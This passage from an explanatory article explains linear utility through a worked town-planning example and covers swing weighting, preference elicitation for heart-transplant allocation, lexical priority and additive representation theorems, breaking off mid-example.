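# Goals as Weights on Features of the World: Linear Utility and Its Assumptions

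## The formula: goals as weights, the world as a list of features

Linear utility is a way of writing down what an agent, such as a person, a committee or a computer program, wants. An analyst describes every possible state of the world by the same short list of numbers, such as how many homes a town has and how much tax its residents pay. The analyst gives each number a weight, which is positive if the agent wants more of that aspect of the world, negative if it wants less, and zero if it is indifferent. The more the agent cares, the larger the weight is in size. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives a single score, and the agent prefers whichever state scores higher.

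Economists, decision analysts, philosophers and computer scientists all use the formula. It is convenient, but it relies on strong assumptions. An agent whose preferences fit the formula values a tenth park as much as the first, and values parks as much in a crowded town as in an empty one. Most of the debate about the formula is over whether people, societies or machines have preferences anything like this, and how much harm it does to treat them as if they do.

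### A town and three plans

Suppose a town council has to pick one of three plans, and residents care about three things in each: new housing (in hundreds of homes), new parks (in hectares) and the yearly tax rise per household (in hundreds of dollars). Plan A brings 400 homes, two hectares of park and a $300 tax rise, which we can write as (4, 2, 3). Plan B is (1, 5, 2) and plan C is (5, 0, 1).

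Housing, parks and tax are the *features*. The list (4, 2, 3) is a *state vector*, s. A vector here is a list of numbers in a fixed order, in this case housing, parks, then tax. Each resident also has a *weight vector*, w, with one weight for each feature in the same order. Ana's is (2, 3, −1), so she wants homes, wants parks even more, and mildly dislikes tax. Ben's is (3, −1, −2), so he wants homes, would prefer fewer parks, and dislikes tax more than Ana does.

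The *dot product* of the two lists, w·s, combines them into a score:

w·s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Ana's score for plan A is (2 × 4) + (3 × 2) + (−1 × 3) = 8 + 6 − 3 = 11. The same calculation gives the other scores.

| Plan | Housing | Parks | Tax | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 15 | −6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 13 |

Ana ranks the plans B, A, C. Ben ranks them C, A, B, the reverse, even though both want housing and neither wants tax. They disagree mostly because they put different weights on parks. If Ben had Ana's weight on parks, his scores would be 12, 14 and 13, and he too would put B first.

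Each weight has a plain reading. One more hectare of park, with housing and tax unchanged, adds 3 to Ana's score and takes 1 off Ben's, and it does so wherever the town starts from. (The size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature, so a bigger number is not automatically a stronger concern.)

### Where the features come from

A real plan includes many details, such as street layouts, contractors, a bus route and the loss of someone's view. The *feature map* is the rule that reduces this full description to a short list of numbers. Choosing it is a substantive decision, because leaving a feature out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero for everyone. For example, if two plans agree on housing, parks and tax, but only one puts the park beside a motorway, each resident must give both plans the same score, whatever the weights.

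Economists commonly represent options as bundles of goods, which are also vectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates a problem with this using a choice between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. The chooser's preference depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture, because she values the goods only as a means to that result. Weights on wood and bricks would therefore be on the wrong things, and they would change whenever her project did.

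The same choice comes up, with much higher stakes, in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked people which of two patients should have priority, and so put the weights on attributes of patients. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses means with ends. Their features describe an allocation policy's effects across the whole system, including deaths on the waiting list, results after transplant, geographic ease and equity. An optimisation program then finds the policy that scores best. Both approaches use a weighted sum, but they sum over different features, which can change who gets a heart.

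Machine learning researchers usually write the feature map explicitly in their notation. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study systems whose decisions affect many people. They represent each situation-action pair as a vector φ of k numbers and assume that person n's utility is φ·θₙ, where θₙ is that person's weight vector. They describe this assumption as standard in theoretical work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training an AI model on people's choices between pairs of its responses.

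### Flat planes and differences

Three numbers can serve as coordinates, so each plan is a point in space and Ana's weight vector is an arrow pointing in the direction (2, 3, −1). The states she finds exactly as good as plan A are those that satisfy

2 × housing + 3 × parks − tax = 11,

and these form a flat plane. The point (7, 0, 3) lies on it, since 14 + 0 − 3 = 11. So does (4, 3, 6), since 8 + 9 − 6 = 11. To get from A to (7, 0, 3) the town gains three units of housing and loses two of parks, a step of (3, −2, 0). The dot product of that step with Ana's weights is 6 − 6 = 0, and a zero dot product between two arrows means that they meet at a right angle. The step from A to (4, 3, 6) is (0, 1, 3), and again 3 − 3 = 0. Every step that leaves Ana equally satisfied is at right angles to w.

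With more than three features, we can't draw the picture, but the algebra stays the same, and mathematicians call the flat set a *hyperplane*. *Hyperplanes and half-spaces*, part of an open textbook by L. El Ghaoui on eCampusOntario, explains that changing the constant on the right-hand side (from 11 to 15, say) slides the hyperplane along the direction of the weights without tilting it. Plan B lies on Ana's plane for 15 and plan C on her plane for 9, and both planes are parallel to her plane for 11. Each plane divides space into two half-spaces, one with everything Ana likes better than the points on the plane and the other with everything she likes less.

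Ana's score rises fastest in the direction of her arrow. The arrow's length is √(4 + 9 + 1), about 3.74, so a step of length 1 in that direction raises her score by 3.74, more than any other step of that length. Because the planes are flat and parallel, the best direction is the same everywhere. Ana therefore has no ideal town. However many parks she gets, the next hectare adds another 3 to her score, which is limited only by what is possible. If the council could blend the three plans in any proportions, each blend would score a weighted average of 11, 15 and 9, so Ana would still ask for pure B and Ben for pure C, both corners of the set of possible blends. Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same in their setting, where each person's ideal outcome is, barring ties, a vertex of the feasible set.

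To compare two plans, we only need to know how they differ. A minus B is (3, −3, 1), meaning three more units of housing, three fewer of parks and one more of tax. Ana's weights give this difference a value of 6 − 9 − 1 = −4, so she prefers B by 4. Ben's give it 9 + 3 − 2 = 10, so he prefers A by 10. Adding ten hectares of park to both plans would change neither preference. Zilberstein and colleagues interpret people's answers the same way. If a participant prefers outcome x to outcome y, then (x − y)·w must be above zero. If the participant calls them equal, it must be zero. Each answer rules out some possible weights, so a good series of questions narrows the range quickly.

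Real people don't always choose the option with the higher score, so Wojtowicz and colleagues let choices be partly random. They use the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the probability of choosing one option over another is eᵈ/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the first option's score minus the second's. Ana's scores for A and B differ by 4, so she has about a 98 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring option.

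### What the ranking leaves open

Doubling all of Ana's weights gives (4, 6, −2) and scores of 22, 30 and 18, so the order is still B, A, C. Multiplying w by any positive number λ multiplies every score by λ, since (λw)·s = λ(w·s). This scales the gaps between scores without changing their order. A negative multiplier would reverse the ranking.

Adding a constant is just as harmless. Suppose the council reports tax the other way round, as how far the rise falls short of $1,000, in hundreds of dollars. Plan A's tax entry of 3 becomes 7, and Ana's weight on it becomes +1 in place of −1. Her scores are now 21, 25 and 19, each exactly 10 higher than before, and every comparison comes out as it did. (Mathematicians reserve "linear" for the case with no constant and call the version with one *affine*. Writers on utility seldom bother, because the constant cancels in every comparison.)

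So a ranking can determine at most the direction of a weight vector, and its length is a matter of convention. Zilberstein and colleagues use two conventions, either making the weights add up to 1 or giving the vector a length of 1. They also require every weight to be zero or more, so a feature such as tax has to enter the list in reversed form. With tax reversed, Ana's weights are (2, 3, 1), and dividing them by their total gives (1/3, 1/2, 1/6).

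Weights can no longer be rescaled freely once choices are partly random. Halving Ana's weights cuts the gap between B and A from 4 to 2, and under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model she then chooses B about 88 per cent of the time instead of 98. Her ranking stays the same, but the length of w now represents how consistently she acts on it. The scale of one person's scores is also unrelated to the scale of another's. Ana's 15 for plan B and Ben's 13 for plan C follow separate conventions, so adding scores across people requires further argument.

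### Linear, additive and expected utility

People who call a utility function "linear" may mean any of three things: that utility is linear in the features, as it is for Ana and Ben; that it is additive over the features, which is a weaker claim; or that expected utility is linear in probabilities.

Dev likes housing and dislikes tax, and he thinks three hectares is the right amount of park. His utility is

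2 × housing − (parks − 3)² − tax,

which gives 4 for plan A, −4 for B and 0 for C. The first hectare of park is worth 5 to him, the second 3, the third 1, and a fourth would cost him 1. No single weight on parks can reproduce that pattern. Still, his utility is a sum with one term for each feature, and what a hectare is worth to him depends only on how many hectares there already are, never on housing or tax. That is what *additive* means. *Factored Utility*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, writes it as f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ), where the functions can have any shape. Linear utility is the special case in which each function is a straight line. Burt, in *Modelling conflict*, a mathematical treatment of social disputes, works mostly with people like Dev, whose utility on each dimension peaks at a personal ideal and falls off as the square of the distance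 from it.

Cara thinks parks are worth having where people live near them. Her utility is housing × parks − tax, which gives 5 for A, 3 for B and −1 for C. An extra hectare of park is worth 4 to her under plan A, 1 under plan B and 5 under plan C, because its value depends on how much housing there is. Her utility is therefore not additive, so it is not linear either. Housing and parks are *complements* for her, meaning each makes the other more valuable. The textbook's example is a traveller who has little use for a flight without a hotel or a hotel without a flight. It also covers *substitutes*, where having one thing makes the other worth less, as with two outings on the same day. Additive utility cannot represent either, and the textbook acknowledges that the assumption is often a poor one. Burt also acknowledges that in many situations utility cannot be separated into one term per dimension,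 but assumes that it can for simplicity.

A few observations will not always show which kind of person one is dealing with. The weights (−0.76, −2.16, 3.78) reproduce Dev's three scores almost exactly, but they imply that he dislikes housing and parks and enjoys paying tax. With three features and only three plans, a perfect linear fit is nearly guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the linear formula is right. Testing the formula requires at least a fourth plan.

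Dev's and Cara's utilities become linear if we change the features. If Dev's list contains (parks − 3)² in place of parks, his utility is linear with weights (2, −1, −1). If Cara's contains the product of housing and parks, hers is linear with weights (1, −1) on that product and on tax. Wojtowicz and colleagues take this approach in general. They assume that utility is linear in the chosen feature map, not in the raw attributes of an outcome, and they handle curves and interactions by using a richer map. This is a fair reply to the objection that the formula cannot handle complements. But if any feature is allowed, the claim of linearity is empty, because anyone's utility is linear when the only feature on the list is that person's utility, with a weight of 1. "Ana has linear utility" has content only once the features are specified, and the more elaborate they are, the less the claim rules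 out.

One reason to keep to the linear case is practical. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if all one knows about two people is that neither ever minds having more of any feature, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features. For linear utilities, they cite a method whose number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the first concerns an exact optimum for two people and the second a close approximation to one person's weights. But the gap between them is enormous and explains much of the formula's popularity among people who run surveys.

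Expected utility is about uncertain prospects. Suppose the council decides to toss a coin between B and C. The probabilities of plans A, B and C are then p = (0, ½, ½), and Ana's utilities for the three are u = (11, 15, 9). Her expected utility is

p·u = (0 × 11) + (½ × 15) + (½ × 9) = 12.

That is more than the 11 she gets from plan A for certain, so she prefers the coin toss. Ben's expected utility from the toss is ½ × (−6) + ½ × 13 = 3.5, slightly less than the 4 he gets from plan A, so he prefers plan A.

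Expected utility, p·u, is also a dot product, which is probably why it gets confused with w·s. But it sums over outcomes rather than features, and it places no condition on how the utilities of those outcomes arise. For Cara, the coin toss is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1. She maximises expected utility even though her utility is neither linear nor additive in housing, parks and tax. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised the formal tools for building numerical utilities of this sort from preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms govern how an agent treats probabilities, so Cara can obey all of them whether or not a hectare of park is always worth the same to her.

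A person's utility can also be linear in the features without her maximising its expectation. A timid version of Ana might rank plans by w·s when she knows what she is getting, but judge any gamble by its worst result. She would value the coin toss at 9 and choose plan A.

An agent with both properties values a gamble only by its average outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model, where a random procedure matters to a linear agent only through the average vector it produces. The average of plans B and C is (3, 2.5, 1.5), and Ana's score for that plan is 6 + 7.5 − 1.5 = 12, the same as her expected utility from the coin toss. Ana is therefore indifferent to risk in the features. Cara is not, since the average plan would be worth 3 × 2.5 − 1.5 = 6 to her and the toss is worth 1. The toss is worth less because neither outcome gives her large amounts of both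 homes and parks.

### States that include other people

The features so far have described the town as a whole, but they can also describe who gets what. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow defined a *social state* as a complete description of the goods each individual holds, the labour each individual does, the resources that go into each kind of production, and the extent of every collective activity, such as municipal services, diplomacy and putting up statues. He treated this description as a vector. He assumed that each member of society can rank all such states, by any standard. His examples include a member of the leisure class who looks only at his income relative to other people's, and a believer in equality who looks at how evenly income is spread.

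The formula doesn't tie an agent to its own interests, because other people's circumstances can also be on the list and carry weights. Suppose the list has two features, Ana's income and Ben's. Weights of (1, 0) make Ana purely self-interested. With (1, 0.5) she is somewhat altruistic, and will give up a dollar if Ben gains more than two. With (1, −0.5) she is envious, and will give up a dollar if Ben loses more than two. Arrow's status-seeker has weights of (1, −1) if he measures his standing by the gap between his income and his neighbour's. Burt also puts weights on other people's aims. Each person pursues a "social ideal" that is a weighted sum of everybody's personal ideals, with one weight for the importance that person attaches to each of the others.

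Arrow's believer in equality is harder to fit. Suppose she prefers incomes of (20, 20) to both (30, 10) and (10, 30). The equal split is the midpoint of the unequal ones, so under any weights its score is the average of their scores, and an average cannot be higher than both numbers. No weights on the two incomes alone can represent her preference. If the feature map also includes the gap between the incomes, a negative weight on the gap can represent it.

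Arrow assumed much less than weights. He assumed that people can order social states consistently, and he held that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare economics. In his framework, Ana's 15 and 11 would mean only that she prefers B to A. He remarked that this generality has a drawback, since an analyst who knew more about people's orderings would have more to work with. Assuming linear utility is a drastic way of claiming to know more, because it replaces an arbitrary ranking of every conceivable society with a single direction in the space of features.

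Arrow also distinguished a person's *tastes*, which rank states by that person's own direct consumption, from the person's *values*, which add general standards such as fairness. He admitted that the line is blurry, because someone who enjoys the sight of a neighbour's well-kept lawn gets a pleasure hardly different from that of having one. Many people feel that preferences about things that are none of the holder's business ought not to count. Arrow did not dispute the feeling, but he denied that a preference's form could show whether it should count. A man's dislike of factory smoke on his own land has the same form as his distaste for the religion of people on another continent. Each is a negative number in a weight vector, and deciding whether to remove it is itself a value judgement.

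## How weights express priorities

### Trade-off rates

Ana's weights on housing, parks and tax are (2, 3, −1). We can learn little about her priorities from the 3 until we compare it with the other weights. A hectare of park adds 3 to her score and a hundred homes add 2, so she would give up as many as 150 homes for one more hectare. This is her *trade-off rate* between parks and housing, which we get by dividing one weight by the other. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, similarly defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another.

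When money is one of the features, trade-off rates work like prices. Ana would accept a tax rise of up to $300 per household for a hectare of park, and up to $200 for a hundred homes. Ben, whose weights are (3, −1, −2), would accept a rise of up to $150 for the hundred homes. His weight on parks is negative, so he would pay up to $50 to have one hectare less.

The size of a weight depends on the units used to measure its feature. If the council's surveyor starts recording parks in tenths of a hectare, plan A's two hectares become 20 and Ana's weight on parks drops from 3 to 0.3. Since 0.3 × 20 is still 6, her preferences are unchanged. If the surveyor also counts homes individually instead of in hundreds, her weight on housing drops from 2 to 0.02. Her weight on parks is now 15 times her weight on housing instead of 1.5 times, but her preferences are still the same, because 15 homes for a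 tenth of a hectare is the same rate as 150 homes for a hectare.

A weight of zero means that the agent would give up nothing to change that feature. A resident who gives housing a positive weight and parks a weight of zero would pave over every park in town for one extra home. She might still care about what parks do, such as reducing floods, but then flooding must be a separate feature with its own weight.

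### A common scale from worst to best

*Factored Utility* gives a canonical form that removes the dependence on units. Each feature gets a local function uᵢ, which is 0 at the feature's worst value and 1 at its best. Utility is then

w₁u₁(X₁) + … + wₙuₙ(Xₙ),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. To find w₁, take two states that differ only in the first feature, one with its best value and one with its worst. The local function goes from 0 to 1 between them, so the difference in utility is exactly w₁. In other words, a canonical weight is the value of moving one feature from worst to best, as a share of the value of moving all of them.

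Across the council's three plans, housing ranges from 1 to 5 (in hundreds of homes), parks from 0 to 5 hectares, and the tax rise from $300 down to $100. Ana's canonical weights follow from these ranges.

| Feature | Worst | Best | Value of the change to Ana | Canonical weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | 5 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.32 |
| Parks | 0 | 5 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 0.60 |
| Tax | 3 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.08 |

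Plan A is three quarters of the way up the housing range, two fifths of the way up the parks range and at the bottom for tax. It scores (0.32 × 0.75) + (0.60 × 0.4) + 0 = 0.48. Plan B scores 0.64 and plan C 0.40, so the order is still B, A, C.

Ben's canonical weights are about 0.57, 0.24 and 0.19. They are all positive, even though he dislikes parks, because his local function for parks is 1 when there is no park and falls to 0 at five hectares. A reader who sees only the weights can't tell whether he wants more parks or fewer, so anyone publishing canonical weights should publish the end points too.

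The local functions can be curved, so this form covers additive utility in general. In an example from the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British civil servants, an emergency service gains 50 points out of 100 when its capacity rises from 80 to 100 calls an hour, but only about 10 when it rises from 180 to 200. To draw such a curve, the analyst asks which level is midway in value between the worst and the best, then asks for the midpoint in value of each half. A local function can also peak in the middle, as Dev's does for parks. According to the manual, this breaks the academic definition of a value function, but many practitioners allow it because it does no harm to the analysis.

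### Swing weighting

So far we have calculated canonical weights from weights we already knew. In practice, nobody knows the weights at the start, so the analyst has to find them by asking questions. *Swing weighting* is a standard way to do this. Suppose Ana has never thought of her preferences as numbers.

1. The analyst describes a town in which every feature is at its worst: 100 new homes, no new park and a $300 tax rise.
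2. Ana considers three changes to that town, each of which moves one feature to its best value: 500 homes in place of 100, five hectares of park in place of none, or a $100 tax rise in place of $300. She ranks these "swings" by how much she would like each one. She puts parks first, then housing, then tax.
3. The top swing gets 100 points and she rates the others against it. She thinks the housing swing is worth about half as much and gives it 50. She gives tax 15.
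4. The points add up to 165. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.30 for housing, 0.61 for parks and 0.09 for tax.

These weights are close to the 0.32, 0.60 and 0.08 in the table, and differ only because she gave round numbers. To recover her trade-off rate, we divide each weight by the range of its feature. This gives 0.121 per hectare of parks and 0.076 per hundred homes, so a hectare is worth 160 homes, compared with the 150 we started with. The Government Analysis Function recommends the ranking in step 2 because people repeat their rankings much more reliably than their ratings.

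Ana's weights depend on the range of each feature as well as on how much she values it. Suppose the council discovers that no site in town can hold more than two hectares of park, and shrinks plan B's park from five hectares to two. The best possible change in parks is now worth 6 to Ana instead of 15. Her weights become 8/16, 6/16 and 2/16, or 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. Parks have dropped from first place to second, although a hectare is worth as much to her as before. The other two weights have gone up only because the weights must add up to 1.

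On the new scale, the old weights would wrongly imply that Ana would give up 375 homes for a hectare. They would also put the shrunken plan B ahead of plan C by 0.64 to 0.40, although C scores higher on her original formula, by 9 to 6. An analyst who takes the ranges from the options therefore has to redo the weights whenever an option that sets the end of a range changes or drops out. Alternatively, the analyst can fix the ranges in advance, wide enough for any option that might come up.

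This is why decision analysts object to asking people how "important" each feature is. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, uses the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important. But if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, safety does almost nothing to separate them and should have a low weight. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, go further and argue that importance weights have no mathematical definition at all. They found that their students would claim to understand swing weights and then go back to rating importance. (In the experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, too, direct importance ratings did not respond to the range.)

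Parnell and Trainor's remedy is a grid with importance along the top and the amount of variation down the side. Anything high on both must get a larger weight than anything in the other cells. The US Army used the grid in its 2005 review of about 100 bases. Using importance as an axis after declaring it undefined is a little odd, though the analysts do have to define it for the decision at hand. The grid also records the reason for each weight, which helps analysts explain the numbers to senior people.

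Small changes in weights can change which option ranks first. In the UK guidance's worked example, two options score 85 and 78.5 when the four criteria have weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 puts the second option ahead, 83 to 82.5. Most people would struggle to say whether a swing should get 50 per cent or 60, so if the winner depends on that difference, its lead is small.

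### Choices instead of numbers

Another approach is to ask only which of two options a person prefers and let a computer work out the weights. (One can also infer weights from what an agent does without asking it anything.)

Take just housing and parks, and let p be Ana's weight on parks and 1 − p her weight on housing. Her original weights of 2 and 3 make p equal to 0.6, but the analyst doesn't know this and asks her about three trades. She would give up 100 homes for one hectare of park, so p is more than 0.5. She would not give up 200 homes for one hectare, so p is less than 2/3, or about 0.667. She would give up 700 homes for five hectares, so p is more than 7/12, or about 0.583. Her three answers have narrowed the possible range of p from a width of 1 to about 0.08.

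With more features the same process takes place in a space where each point is a possible weight vector. Ana prefers plan B to plan A, and B minus A is (−3, 3, −1), so her weights must satisfy

−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃ > 0.

The weight vectors that make the left side zero form a plane, which passes through the origin because setting all three weights to zero satisfies the equation. Her answer rules out every weight vector on one side of the plane. Each further answer does the same with another plane, and the remaining vectors form a shrinking wedge with flat sides. The best questions have planes that pass near the middle of this wedge, so that either answer rules out a large part of it.

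### Weights for heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues built a questionnaire on this principle for heart transplant policy. Participants compare two hypothetical sets of six outcomes for the whole US system and choose one or answer "too close to call". The computer picks the questions in two phases.

In the first phase, which lasts up to 30 questions, the method uses a central point of the remaining region as its current guess. It then constructs two sets of results that score equally under this guess and differ in the direction where the guess is least certain. Whichever set the participant chooses, the answer cuts the region near its middle. This is quick, but it can stall, and the number of questions it will need can't be guaranteed in advance.

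The second phase works because a linear agent's score rises fastest in the direction of her weights. If every set of results is a vector of length 1, the one she likes best points in that direction, so finding it reveals her weights. The computer generates millions of candidate vectors, asks the participant to rank a small sample by comparing two at a time, and discards every candidate that her answers imply is no better than her favourite in the sample. It repeats this until few candidates are left. The expected number of questions has a proven upper limit.

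The study normalises the weights differently in its two phases, making them add up to 1 in the first and form a vector of length 1 in the second. With six features, converting an error bound from one normalisation to the other can increase it by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

Zilberstein and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people with random weights. Choosing questions at random did not reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. The first phase alone needed up to about 50 questions, and the second alone needed more than 100 when the target accuracy was high. Combining the phases took fewer questions than using either alone, and about as many as the best earlier method. When the simulated people made mistakes, the combined method's error was 30 per cent lower than that of the earlier method.

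The next stage involved real people. Twenty-six participants from academic communities, over half of them with doctorates, finished after an average of 40 questions each. Another 22, nearly half of those who started, gave up after an average of about eight questions and are not included in the results.

Each participant who finished then answered ten new questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding those marked "too close to call". The figure rises to 91.2 per cent if wrong predictions count as correct when the two scores are within 0.1 of each other. But that margin is generous, since the current US policy scores less than 0.16 below the best possible one on the average participant's weights.

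Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models the answers of thirteen participants who had explained some of their choices in words, along with those explanations. The best result was 79.2 per cent accuracy, against 82.3 per cent for the linear weights on the same people, a difference of four questions out of 130. This is decent evidence that the linear model is hard to beat with so few answers per person. It is weaker evidence that these people's preferences are linear, because the researchers did not fit curved local functions or interactions, and without repeated questions we can't tell how many of the misses were inconsistent answers.

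The average weights were as follows.

| Outcome | Range | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50–100% | 0.28 |
| Transplant rate within one year | 40–100% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor communities | 20–80% | 0.09 |
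| Miles travelled per heart (fewer is better) | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 |

The ranges matter here, as they did for Ana. Dividing each weight by its range shows that an extra year of life per heart is worth about four percentage points of waiting-list survival, or about 540 miles of travel. If the scale for distance had run to 2,000 miles, the same preferences would have given distance a weight of almost 0.08. Averaging the weights also hides large differences between participants and assumes that one person's weights are comparable with another's.

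Finally, Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to score well on these weights and ran it on real patient and donor records from April to December 2019. It scored 0.441, against 0.308 for the current rules and 0.466 for an ideal policy that uses information about the future. They report that the current rules achieve 66 per cent of the ideal score and their policy 95 per cent. These percentages are unreliable because they depend on the scale's zero point. Counting years of life from zero instead of five would add about 0.11 to every score and raise the current rules to about 73 per cent of the ideal. The differences between scores would stay the same, and the new policy closes about 84 per cent of the gap between the current rules and the ideal.

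But a simple policy that always picks the patient with the most predicted years to gain, and ignores the other five outcomes, closes 77 per cent of the gap. So most of the improvement comes from the top priority, and the other weights add a modest amount, mainly for disadvantaged patients. Among patients from poor communities, the transplant rate is 66.2 per cent under the new policy and 60.8 per cent under the simple one.

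### Absolute priority

If all weights are finite and nonzero, a large enough gain in one feature can make up for any loss in another. Some people reject this for certain features. They hold that one feature has *absolute* (or *lexical*) priority over another, meaning that any gain in the first, however small, outweighs any loss in the second. The second feature then matters only when options are tied on the first, just as a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only when their first letters match.

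Weights can sometimes reproduce such a ranking exactly. Suppose two features each take whole-number values from 0 to 9. With weights of 10 and 1, the state (3, 0) scores 30 and (2, 9) scores 29. The score is the two-digit number formed by the two values, so the first feature decides the ranking unless two states tie on it. This works because the smallest possible gain in the first feature, worth 10, exceeds the largest possible gain in the second, worth 9.

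If the first feature can vary continuously, no finite weight can guarantee that it always takes priority over the second, because it has no smallest gain. With weights of 1,000 and 1, a gain of 0.0005 in the first feature adds only 0.5 to the score, so a gain of one unit in the second outweighs it. If the first weight is raised to a million, the same happens for any gain in the first feature smaller than one millionth.

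Dean's economics lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a short proof that no numerical utility function, linear or curved, can represent absolute priority between two continuous features. Suppose there were such a function, u. For each value a of the first feature, u(a, 2) is higher than u(a, 1), so there is an interval of numbers between them. Because the first feature has priority, u(b, 1) is higher than u(a, 2) for any b larger than a, so the intervals for different values never overlap. Each interval must contain a fraction, and no two intervals can share one, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers. This is impossible because there are fewer fractions than real numbers.

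In practice every measurement has a smallest step, so a big enough weight would always be enough to give one feature absolute priority. But ties become very rare when the measurement is fine. If years of life gained had absolute priority and analysts calculated them to three decimal places, the other five transplant outcomes would hardly ever affect the decision.

Real systems that give one feature absolute priority tend to make that feature coarse. The current US rules for hearts, as Zilberstein and colleagues describe them, sort patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood match and distance. Patients in a higher tier always come first, and waiting time matters only within a tier. Urgency does not have absolute priority, since patients in the second most urgent group within 500 nautical miles come before those in the most urgent group who are farther away.

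A more common solution is to make the non-negotiable part a constraint instead of a term in the weighted sum. In the transplant simulations, donor and patient must have compatible blood types and be within 1,000 nautical miles of each other, and no number of extra life years can override these requirements. Under *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, officials discard any option that falls below the minimum standard on a critical factor before they weigh anything. The Government Analysis Function allows minimum levels for the same purpose but warns against setting them stricter than necessary.

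Unlike absolute priority, a constraint treats a near miss the same as a total failure, and it doesn't affect the ranking of options that pass. Suppose the council requires at least 200 homes. This rules out plan B, which has 100, even though it was Ana's favourite. It would also rule out a plan with 199 homes and fifty hectares of park. Only A and C are left. They differ by just 100 homes, two hectares of park and $200 in tax, which makes Ana's canonical weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Her weight on housing has fallen from 0.32 because the constraint already guarantees most of what she cared about there, and she chooses plan A.

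## What one agent's preferences must be like for the formula to fit

Cara's utility is housing × parks − tax, so no weights fit her, but swing weighting would still produce some. She could rank the three swings and give them points, and the analyst could divide each score by the total, without anything in the procedure revealing the mistake. To find out whether a person has weights at all, we need conditions that the person's choices must satisfy. A *representation theorem* lists conditions on comparisons between states under which a particular formula must fit.

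A utility function of any shape can represent an agent's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of states, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are *transitive* if an agent who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. Both conditions are necessary because the ordering of numbers satisfies them.

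### Independence between features

Suppose the council offers one more hectare of park for an extra $200 of tax per household. In a town with 400 new homes, Cara gains 4 from the hectare and loses 2 from the tax, so she accepts. In a town with 100 new homes, she gains only 1 from the hectare, so she refuses. Her answer depends on housing, which the trade does not change. Ana gains 3 from the hectare and loses 2 from the tax in either town, so she accepts in both. Dev, who thinks three hectares is the right amount, also gives the same answer in both towns.

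Ana's and Dev's preferences both satisfy *preferential independence*. When either of them ranks states that differ only in some features, the ranking does not depend on the levels of the features the states share. Every additive utility has this property, because a shared feature adds the same amount to each state's score and so cancels in the comparison.

Independence can hold in only one direction. In *Preference Handling*, the computer scientists Brafman and Domshlak describe a buyer who, within any brand, prefers a cheap car to an expensive one. Among cheap cars he prefers a Toyota to a BMW, and among expensive ones a BMW to a Toyota. His preference about price is independent of brand, but his preference about brand depends on price. No additive utility function can represent his preferences, because its brand term would have to favour Toyota among cheap cars and BMW among expensive ones.

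### The additive theorem

With some further conditions, independence is also enough. The economist Gerard Debreu proved this in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that

- every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest,
- at least three features matter, meaning that a change in that feature alone sometimes makes a state better or worse, and
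- the preferences are *continuous*, meaning that if x is better than y, states close enough to x are also better than y, and x is better than states close enough to y.

Then each feature has a function such that the sum f₁(s₁) + … + fₙ(sₙ) is higher for the better of any two states. Each feature has to vary over an unbroken range. The standard way to violate continuity is to give one such feature absolute priority over another.

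*The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) states the result as an equivalence and needs a simpler form of independence. If two states have the same level of one feature, changing that feature to the same new level in both must leave their ranking unchanged. This also covers states that share several features, because we can change those features one at a time.

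Suppose we want to find Dev's curve for parks using only his ranking of options. We use a tax rise from $100 to $200 as a yardstick. We ask how much park, starting from none, would just make up for the tax rise, and he answers 0.17 hectares. We ask again starting from 0.17 hectares, and he says the total would have to reach 0.35. The steps get longer as the total approaches three hectares, which he reaches on the ninth step, a full hectare long. Each step is worth the same to him because it makes up for the same tax rise, so we can plot his curve by counting steps.

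But are they really worth the same, or only when we measure them against tax? Suppose the first step also makes up for the loss of 50 homes. Then Dev must be indifferent between all four of these states, where h is any number of homes:

1. 0.35 hectares, h homes, $200 tax
2. 0.17 hectares, h homes, $100 tax
3. no park, h + 50 homes, $100 tax
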